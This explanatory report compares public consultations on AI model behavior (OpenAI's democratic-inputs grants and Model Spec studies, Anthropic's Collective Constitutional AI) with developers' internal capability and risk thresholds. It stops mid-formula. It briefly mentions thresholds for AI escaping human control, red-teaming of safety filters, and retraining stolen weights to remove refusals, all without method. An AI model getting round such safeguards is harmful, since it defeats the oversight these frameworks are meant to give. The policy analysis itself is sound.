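# Why AI developers asked the public about model behavior and not about acceptable risk

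## What is the difference between rules for model behavior and thresholds for risk?

From 2023 on, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Meta (the owner of Facebook and maker of the Llama models) ran or paid for exercises in which members of the public said how the companies' AI models should behave. In the same years, all three companies were also deciding which abilities would make a model too dangerous to build or release and, at least implicitly, how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. They made those decisions in-house, without asking the public.

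Model behavior is what a model says, does or refuses to do when people use it. Developers shape it mainly in training, and some write down the behavior they want. A constitution is a list of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic has one for Claude, and OpenAI's nearest counterpart is the Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave.

Developers set their limits on severe harms, such as mass-casualty weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, in a separate document called a safety framework. It contains capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is instead a limit on how likely and how severe the harm from a model may be, above which the risk counts as unacceptable.

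This report also uses two terms from research on public opinion. A representative sample is a group that resembles the whole population in age, sex, region, education and so on, so a researcher can draw conclusions about the population from a thousand or so people. A website where anyone can vote doesn't provide such a sample. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected, broadly representative group that learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations, usually over several days. Unlike an ordinary survey, which records the opinions people already hold, an assembly records the opinions they reach after this process. The difference probably doesn't matter much for a question like whether a chatbot may swear, but it matters a lot for the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic, since hardly anyone arrives with an opinion on that.

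### One pathogen, three questions

Whether a chatbot should explain how people catch a particular bacterium from livestock is a question about model behavior. A farmer or a veterinary student has good reasons to ask, the answer is in any textbook, and a refusal would annoy nearly everyone without stopping anyone. If the user goes on to ask how to grow the bacterium in bulk and spread it through the air, the balance of benefit and harm changes. Somebody has to write a rule that separates the two requests. The training team then puts the rule into the constitution or its equivalent, trains the model on examples of good and bad replies, and perhaps adds a classifier, a second program that screens conversations and blocks some of them.

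A developer with a new model has to decide what level of ability to help make a weapon must stop its release. Evaluators have to measure what people can do with the model that they couldn't do without it, which no single reply can show, and somebody has to decide how much help is too much. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two capability thresholds for this. A model reaches the first, for known weapons, when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The second is for novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds. The executives who decide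 on release act on thresholds like these. They can hold the model back, restrict who gets it, or pay for stronger safeguards first.

A risk threshold states what yearly chance of a mass-casualty event is acceptable, so it needs a value for likelihood as well as one for severity. Neither of Anthropic's biological thresholds includes a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a government accepted one chance in 100,000 per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. That would mean ten expected deaths a year, while one chance in 1,000 would mean a thousand. No one can work out from microbiology which figure to accept, and expected deaths may be the wrong measure anyway, because many people would regard one attack that kills a million people as worse than a million separate fatal accidents.

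Regulators in other industries commonly set and enforce such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

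Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model can follow every behavior rule and still exceed a capability threshold, because its good behavior is only as reliable as the protections around it. For the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic wants a developer to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Anthropic lists restrictions on model behavior among the likely safeguards, so behavior rules are part of a safety framework. But even if the public voted on every refusal, it would not have decided how reliable those refusals must be, or how dangerous the model's underlying capabilities are allowed to be.

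### Why a capability threshold already contains a judgment about risk

Koessler and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, observe that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it trains or releases a powerful model, whether or not it states that level. Their example is a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. In 2024, companies did not appear to have limits in that form. If they had set limits at all, they had based them on what a model can do.

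A decent practical reason for this is that evaluators can test a model's abilities, while estimates of the resulting harm are still very unreliable. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is even easier to measure but is an even poorer indicator of danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. The case for risk thresholds is that they are set in terms of what people care about. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to rationalize a convenient answer once a model is finished. However, a numerical limit gives the company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and risk is harder to estimate for a general-purpose technology than for a nuclear reactor.

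As a compromise, the paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Anyone who defines a risk threshold has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about each of these. These are mostly value judgments, which is why the paper calls regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". It also notes that whoever sets a threshold can involve the public, and cites a 1983 consultation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

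Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about numerical estimates. They argue that for rare or novel catastrophes, an estimate tends to give a very broad plausible range and no clear line. More relevant here, they also argue that capability evaluations can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. If so, as seems very likely, an executive who decides how much a model may help a graduate student has also decided, without stating a number, how much danger other people will live with.

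The same paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, defines intolerable risk far more broadly than developers' frameworks do. Those frameworks concentrate on catastrophic misuse and on models that act autonomously, while Raman and her co-authors also include severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in values and social norms. They recommend that "multi-stakeholder deliberations" set the thresholds, a phrase that can mean many things. Their own consultation consisted of a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, a much broader group than one company's leadership but not a sample of the public.

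### What developers promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary promises by 16 companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Companies that did not already have safety frameworks promised to publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

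In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, so a company could keep the promise without stating how likely any harm was.

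The companies agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outside parties such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks and in judging whether the framework is adequate. A company could satisfy that promise by writing that the public takes no part. Still, the wording shows that by May 2024 the companies and governments had thought of the public as a possible participant in decisions about severe risk, and had chosen to make its participation optional.

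According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. If they had set these thresholds quickly, the companies would have had an outside limit to work from. But in February 2025, Raman and colleagues still found no common definition, scale or policy for deciding which AI risks are intolerable.

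### How Anthropic sets its thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in 2026. The main change came with version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework.

The earlier text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the capability thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place at once, it promised to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels". The rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic's reason, given in the version of 8 July 2026, is that the world might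 become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on. Anthropic therefore hopes to advance the industry-wide recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Whether this fits the Seoul promise is debatable. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy models above the thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But they reserved the right to change their approaches if they published their reasons, and Anthropic did publish them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi reprints a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin. One is that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly safety decisions, including very aggressive filtering of biological content.

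The policy's language is now closer to the language of risk than it used to be, but it gives no figures for risk. Its recommendations depend on whether users will become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, and Anthropic doesn't define "significantly". Two threshold rows include numbers, but these measure capability. For instance, AI research counts as automated if progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, or if models could replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic weighs harm against benefit itself and publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, which state whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

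The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and another for automated AI research. The company's separate list of safety goals changes too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal from February 2026 to find ways around the company's chemical and biological filters at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty program do. Anthropic judged in October that it had met the goal and removed it from the list.

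Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an internal Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board of directors approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Outside influence comes mainly through experts. Anthropic commits to seek external review of its Risk Reports and argues that, ideally, third parties would judge every leading developer's safety case. To explain its revisions, Anthropic cites new knowledge about capabilities, better technical safeguards and the behavior of other developers. It does not mention consulting the public, which receives the result through a web page meant, in Anthropic's words, to "inform the public of any developments".

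### How OpenAI and Meta set theirs

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. The April 2025 revision set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needed them during development. OpenAI defined the severe harm it wanted to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not specify the probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable, which a risk threshold also requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee had oversight. Proposed changes to the framework went through the same group and leadership.

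This arrangement met its hardest case so far in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the new model GPT-6 Astra as the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the top capability threshold. Two days later OpenAI began a limited release, keeping the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The company itself judged that these restrictions were enough. They may have been, but that depends on how much remaining risk one is prepared to accept, which the framework did not specify.

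Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, just before the summit in France. The framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It started from outcomes, with Meta's staff and outside specialists describing catastrophic scenarios and asking whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry one out. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the danger, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, Meta would not release it. Meta called these levels risk thresholds. By the definitions of Koessler and her co-authors, they are closer to capability thresholds, because they specify what a model contributes to a scenario, not how likely the scenario is. Senior managers at Meta made the final decision.

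METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison suggests the three companies are typical. The shared components are capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on deployment and conditions for halting deployment. They do not include public input or risk thresholds with a stated likelihood.

### Chief executives on acceptable risk

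Where the frameworks don't state an acceptable level of risk, company leaders sometimes do so loosely in interviews. In early October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico's newsletter Decoded that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. Reuters' *AI benefits warrant accepting some risks, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* places the remark in a disagreement with Anthropic over regulation and who should have access to powerful models. Altman said he would reject a deal that promised no major hacks, no misuse and no scams but left the technology with one laboratory, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good with it than bad.

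The Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* also reports that Altman said some dangers are too extreme to accept, including a serious loss of control over AI. He therefore has a rough risk threshold, since he would tolerate some level of scams and hacks but not a loss of control. But he doesn't give a likelihood for either. Any release of a powerful model presumably carries some small chance of extreme harm, and "not acceptable" could mean a chance of one in a million or one in a hundred. He also doesn't say whether he would accept some risk of the mass-casualty attack in the pathogen example, which falls somewhere between a scam and a loss of control.

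The journalist Mathur, however, reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had delayed the training by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also called for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they judged unacceptable. Regulators would then make the final decision, as they already do for aircraft and reactors. Until such a law exists, the companies' own leaders choose both Anthropic's higher standard and OpenAI's tolerance for some bad things.

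## What did OpenAI's grant program ask the public?

Seven months before it adopted its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI invited outsiders to work out how the public could help write the rules for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), published on 25 May, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with a "democratic process", in which a broadly representative group of people exchanges opinions, discusses them and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release its code for anyone to use. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 14 July, leaving them about fourteen weeks to finish the work.

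The results would not bind OpenAI, "at least for now", which seems fair enough for a pilot with untested methods. OpenAI told applicants that the specific answers mattered less than better methods for getting them. It also described the grants as a complement to government regulation and warned applicants about "participation washing", which means consulting people for show.

OpenAI's stated aims went well beyond how chatbots should behave. It wrote that the governance of the most powerful systems, and decisions about deploying them, "must have strong public oversight". It called the grants a step towards democratic oversight of artificial general intelligence and, eventually, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Whether to deploy a powerful model is the kind of decision that a capability threshold governs, so a reader of the announcement might have expected a question about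 it.

### The eight suggested questions

Applicants could choose from a list of eight policy questions or write their own. In shortened form, OpenAI suggested asking:

- how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes
- how it should answer questions about the views of public figures
- when it may give medical, financial or legal advice
- when it may offer emotional support
- whether a model that reads images may identify a person's gender, race, emotion or name
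- how varied the people should be when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO" or "a nurse"
- whether answers about women's rights or LGBTQ rights should change with the local culture
- which categories of content developers should limit or deny, and by what criteria

The last question comes closest to asking about risk. A participant could answer "instructions for spreading a pathogen" and add that the number of people who might die should be a criterion, which would begin to express a view on severity. But the question assumes the model already exists. Someone who answers "deny all help with weapons" has set a rule for its behavior without setting a capability threshold or a risk threshold.

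OpenAI limited the grants to model behavior, where it could test a recommendation by changing the model. The list did not rule out a question about risk, since teams could write their own questions. Recursive Public, a funded project, and a June 2023 survey by OpenAI's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, came closer to such a question.

### How Collective Dialogues turned comments into a policy

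Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten. One of them, the Collective Dialogues team, used its grant to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's method in enough detail to trace how a comment becomes a rule.

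Before anyone comments, the organizers choose the policy issue and the population they want to represent. Participants have no part in choosing the issue, so the organizers hold the power of agenda-setting, which is deciding which questions to ask and which to leave out.

The organizers then recruit a group of 200 to 300 people that matches the US census in age, sex and other characteristics. Participants use Remesh, an online discussion platform, to read about the issue, answer open questions, and vote on each other's answers. There are too many answers for each person to read them all, so each votes on a small fraction, and software estimates how that person would have voted on the rest.

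Next, the team looks for answers that have support across different social groups, which a simple majority count can miss. In the dialogue on vaccines, 273 people considered what an assistant should do when there is no medical consensus. One participant wanted it to give all the available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency. Another wanted it to explain that there is a debate and present the arguments. Both answers had an estimated 55% agreement overall. But agreement with the CDC answer ranged from 46% among people under 34 to 63% among those aged 55 and over, while agreement with the debate answer was at least 51% in every age, sex and religious group listed.

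The team ranks answers by "max-min bridging agreement", which essentially scores each answer by its lowest level of agreement in any group and prefers the highest scores. On the groups just mentioned, the debate answer would score 51 and the CDC answer 46. A third participant's suggestion that assistants should avoid the topic altogether would also score 51. These were middling answers, and the ones the team used probably scored higher, but the example shows that bridging can rank contradictory advice equally, in which case someone still has to choose.

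GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, summarizes the top answers and drafts policy clauses from them. For each clause, it also finds the most closely related answer and estimates how well that answer justifies the clause. The organizers pick by hand the clauses for a first policy. Experts suggest corrections and point out gaps, a new representative group comments on the revised text, and the organizers adjust it again. Finally, a larger sample votes on every clause and on the policy as a whole.

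Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, who wrote around 5,000 responses and cast nearly 100,000 votes. The three policies ended with 75–81% support overall and at least 70–75% in every demographic group the team examined. Konya and colleagues estimate that a citizens' assembly takes months to prepare and costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

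These are good results for a subject as divisive as vaccines, but there are reasons to discount them somewhat. Participants in the final vote judged a finished policy without an alternative to compare it with, and people often approve a sensible text that they would not have chosen. The team also evaluated its own method, on a platform that Konya co-founded.

The procedure can start from any policy issue, not just chatbots, and the team hoped that governments and diplomats would use it for political deadlocks and peace deals. In the autumn of 2023, the team could have run it again for about another $10,000 to ask what chance of an AI-assisted attack is acceptable, though participants might not have learned enough about the question in one online session to give useful answers.

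### Values, representative statements and cases

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team tried to identify the values behind people's opinions on specific replies, since those opinions can be shallow. Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI, described the method at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). A participant discusses a contentious case with a chatbot. In Lee's example, a teenage girl from a religious family is considering an abortion and asks what to do. The participant explains which values matter in answering her and why, and the chatbot writes these up as "value cards". Participants then review and compare the cards. The team uses their comparisons to build a "moral graph", a map of how people relate the values to one another, which a developer could use to fine-tune a model (train it further on selected data).

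The approach presumably appeals because two people who would vote in opposite ways on abortion might still agree that good advice helps the girl think clearly or find someone she trusts. Such agreement wouldn't show that a model trained on the graph behaves any better, and the team was still trying to fine-tune one when Lee spoke in April 2024.

The Generative Social Choice team devised a method, based on mathematical theory, for choosing a few statements that show the range of opinion as well as some common ground. Bridging, by contrast, selects statements that few groups object to, so it may leave out a minority's unusual view. The team's method resembles proportional representation. If five statements are to represent 100 people, a like-minded group of 20 has a fair claim to one of them. The drawback is that a developer who receives five positions still has to write one default rule or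 offer several.

The Case Law team, from the University of Washington, borrowed its method from courts. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on the team, said at the same event that broad principles leave too much open. A rule to present "both sides" of a political question doesn't help a Canadian user comparing four parties. So the team collected concrete cases. For legal advice, it used 33 questions, some taken from a Reddit forum and others written by an attorney on the team. Twenty attorneys, legal scholars and law students, in six groups, then looked at possible AI replies and wrote down what they considered in judging them.

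Those considerations can be used to generate more cases. For example, if impartiality matters, the question about the Canadian parties can come from a voter who wants a neutral overview or from a campaign manager who wants to promote the Greens. A model can later look up the most similar case or be trained on people's ratings of the replies. In this project, though, specialists' judgment shaped the collection. Feng said the wider public could rate replies or contribute cases later.

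### What OpenAI said it learned

In its January 2024 summary of the program, OpenAI reported that many teams had found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". It concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach people's more stable values and sensitive or frequent enough to catch real changes of view. Repeating the process often is workable for a chatbot's tone, because a company can change a default next month. It would work less well for a risk threshold, which a company needs to set in advance.

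Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. This may have raised the approval figures for Collective Dialogues, which recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Matching a sample to the census by age or education does not correct for enthusiasm for technology. Most teams struggled to reach people with little internet access. Even when teams reached them, the tools could fail. In the Philippines, a team from the news organization Rappler had trouble transcribing group discussions because speech recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages poorly.

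OpenAI's main evidence that polarized groups can agree came from Collective Dialogues, whose guidelines all had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. However, every session included a small group who thought it was wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting produced rules they strongly disliked. A clause saying the policy should be updated regularly as AI improves was much less contentious, averaging 85% support. Two teams also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public is capable of helping guide AI behavior.

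### The Collective Alignment team

In the same post, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting public input on model behavior and incorporating it into OpenAI's models, and would test the grant prototypes in pilots.

Lee contrasted the new team, Collective Alignment, with OpenAI's Superalignment team. Superalignment was working on how to get AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intentions, while Collective Alignment dealt with whose values the systems should reflect. He used a framework in which the "democratization" of AI can refer to its use, its development, its profits or its governance, which includes decisions about whether AI should be developed and by whom. He thought governance was probably the most important of the four.

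Lee's example of the team's own work was again about model behavior. For conversations about mental health, experts would first review sample cases and identify what mattered in them. Members of the public would say what outcomes they wanted and vote on one another's suggestions, and the experts would then draft the model's behavior. Lee's reason for this division was that a psychologist may know how to encourage somebody to seek help but has no special authority to decide whether a chatbot should keep talking or send the person to a human. One could divide decisions about biological risk similarly, with evaluators measuring what a model can do and the public saying how much danger it will accept.

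Lee said a company would want public input because he expected it to increase trust, make products work better in local markets, and keep models from behaving in ways that would provoke harsher legislation. He also mentioned interest in outside input among staff working on new model deployments, but did not say whether it would affect the decision to deploy.

The team's fate is not entirely clear. Tyna Eloundou, who wrote the January 2024 announcement with Lee, was still working on collective alignment in 2025 and 2026, but by then OpenAI was calling it a "research effort". The collective alignment team is easily confused with the mission alignment team, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up that team and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

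### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people as preparation for broader public input into the Model Spec. That August it published a larger exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

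OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible replies to each, and did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Participants ranked the replies, gave their reasons, scored prepared criteria for a good reply and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI then had a model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same replies according to the Spec.

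On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants and the ranker disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is slightly weaker evidence of agreement with the Spec than it appears, because it measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI had earlier trained that model, GPT-5 Thinking, on human preference data, so the model could have matched participants partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI acknowledged that this training had probably influenced the ranker.

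OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and checked whether applying it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a model checked against the reasons participants had given. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not have done the same for a much larger group. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

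The proposals then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a page by a vendor of AI services, reproduces the wording of one adopted change, a modest clarification. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allowed political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, and made explicit that this applied to any topic, politician, party or campaign.

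OpenAI set aside two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the danger of large-scale, individualized political targeting. A large share also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account, but it draws on the same OpenAI publication, so it isn't independent confirmation.

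The decision on political content matters most here because it depended on a judgment about risk. OpenAI argued that people who rank replies to single prompts may not consider what happens when millions of users get the same service. That is a good reason not to treat the rankings as final, but OpenAI had designed the exercise so that participants judged each reply in isolation. It never asked them how much risk of mass manipulation they would accept in exchange for freer political writing, and its own staff made that trade-off in the internal review.

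OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher it fell in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the top of that hierarchy consists of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, including rules against behavior that could contribute to catastrophic risks. There are decent reasons to protect such rules from a survey of 1,000 people, but as a result, even an exercise devoted to model behavior gave participants the least influence over the behavior that could contribute to catastrophes.

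### Later rounds in 2026

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a further analysis of the same participants' answers. To learn why people had preferred one reply to another, they focused on the criteria, which participants had rated from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to know how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favored both a reply that states a clear moral objection and one that keeps a neutral tone without scolding. The prompts drew on a dozen parts of the Model Spec, including "Stay in bounds", the section with hard safety rules, but OpenAI selected principles that people could plausibly see as matters of opinion.

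The team also ran a new study with 982 people: 685 earlier participants and 297 new recruits from 31 countries. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three replies. A score based on the earlier criteria picked the reply an individual preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It matched the group's average ordering about three-quarters of the time. The score was therefore a usable guide to a group's preferences but a weak guide to any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues presented the data as a research tool and stressed that the criteria were the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

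In a post two months later, OpenAI still listed collective alignment as one of its ways of collecting public feedback on how models behave. Anyone at the company could propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approved the final text. OpenAI said in the same post that its Preparedness Framework covered the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require.

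## What did Anthropic ask the public, and how did the answers reach a model?

OpenAI's grants paid mainly for ways to collect and combine opinions. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which was also working with OpenAI, ran an experiment that went on to train a model on what the public had said. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI*, their paper, describes the many small decisions they made, so a reader can follow a participant's suggestion from the web page to the model and see where suggestions about anything other than a chatbot's replies dropped out.

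Anthropic could take this step because it already trained its models on written principles, using a method called Constitutional AI. For each of many prompts, a grader model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developers use these choices to train a preference model to score replies, then train the chatbot further by rewarding it for replies with high scores. If they change only the principles, the chatbot's behavior should change to match.

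In the older method, paid workers compare the model's replies, and nobody else can read the standards they apply. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, prefers Constitutional AI partly because the public can read a list of principles and argue about it. CIP chose Constitutional AI for much the same reason.

### Who took part

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The team could not match the sample by race with the company's tools.

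Candidates also had to answer two multiple-choice questions, one about what they had discussed with friends and family in the past month and one about what news they had read in the past four months. Only people who picked generative AI or ChatGPT both times were invited. The team added this screen after pilots in which confused participants submitted off-topic or nonsensical statements.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. However, someone who knew about ChatGPT but hadn't talked about it in the past month would have failed the screen. So although the participants resembled the country in four respects, they all followed AI at least a little. That seems acceptable for a question about how a chatbot should talk, since these people were more likely to use one. It would be harder to defend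 for a question about catastrophic risk, because the people screened out would also face the risk.

### What participants saw on Polis

On the web page, Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It told them that AI researchers would use the rules to train a chatbot, and asked for principles for how the chatbot should behave.

The page used a modified version of Polis, an open-source tool on which participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on one another's short statements but don't discuss them with each other. In this version, participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Altogether they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, a few dozen per person.

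Polis then sorts the participants into opinion groups based on how they voted, without using age or party. It treats each person's votes as a position among all possible combinations of votes, compresses those positions onto a flat map, and groups people who land near each other, which here produced two groups.

The instructions and examples in Anthropic's experiment, not the tool, kept participants to the subject of chatbots. In a March 2026 exercise, *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, 62 people used the same tool to vote on statements about which uses of AI they would accept in care, government and everyday life.

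The examples were 21 seed statements that the team wrote to give the first participants something to vote on. In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed things that were out of scope. Seven of the statements drew on the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude. All 21 were about what "the AI" should or shouldn't do, which presupposed that it would exist. The team labeled three as related to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster: the AI should not harm anyone, should be obedient to the user, and should not act in a way that might threaten humanity. The organizers had therefore thought about extreme danger, but only as a possible result of a chatbot behaving badly. Participants who read these examples would not have guessed that they could also answer "Anthropic should not build a model that can do X."

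In the voting data that Huang and colleagues released, three seeds, on marginalized communities, historical injustice and the common good, each received more than 900 votes, so most participants must have seen them. Most of the participants' own statements received far fewer. The team wrote that the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them, but these counts suggest otherwise. None of the three seeds reached the final constitution, but they showed nearly everyone what kind of statement the organizers wanted.

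### What the moderators removed

CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance. Its moderators removed duplicates and anything hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They rewrote statements where they could, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They kept 275 of the 1,127 statements. Huang and colleagues give examples of what the moderators removed but don't say how many statements were removed for each reason, and many may have been repeats.

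The moderators removed irrelevant statements, and they judged relevance partly by whether a constitution could put a statement into effect. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything, and a demand that the AI keep up with current events because a list of principles can't achieve that.

In October 2023, before the paper came out, Anthropic published a post with the same title. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* adds that the moderators removed statements about "product capabilities rather than normative values". One example is a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record and to set it up to limit illegal uses. The moderators had a practical reason, since a constitution can't be used to check anyone's record. But who may use a powerful model is surely a question of values, and a developer that worries about dangerous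 capabilities has to answer it, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

The moderators also didn't apply the distinction strictly. They left "The AI should speak all languages" in the vote, although it clearly describes a product capability. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

When a moderator rejects a statement that people have already voted on, Polis also ignores those votes when sorting people into groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) describes this effect and reports that it applied to 180,944 votes across 119 Polis conversations. If a statement about access or release had sharply divided participants, rejecting it would have hidden that division from the analysis. But participants responded to rejected statements more by passing than by disagreeing, so many of these statements may just have been unclear or of little interest.

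### How group-aware consensus works

The team next had to decide how much agreement was enough. It used a measure called group-aware consensus, which is the product, over all opinion groups, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. With two groups, the formula for a statement s is:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

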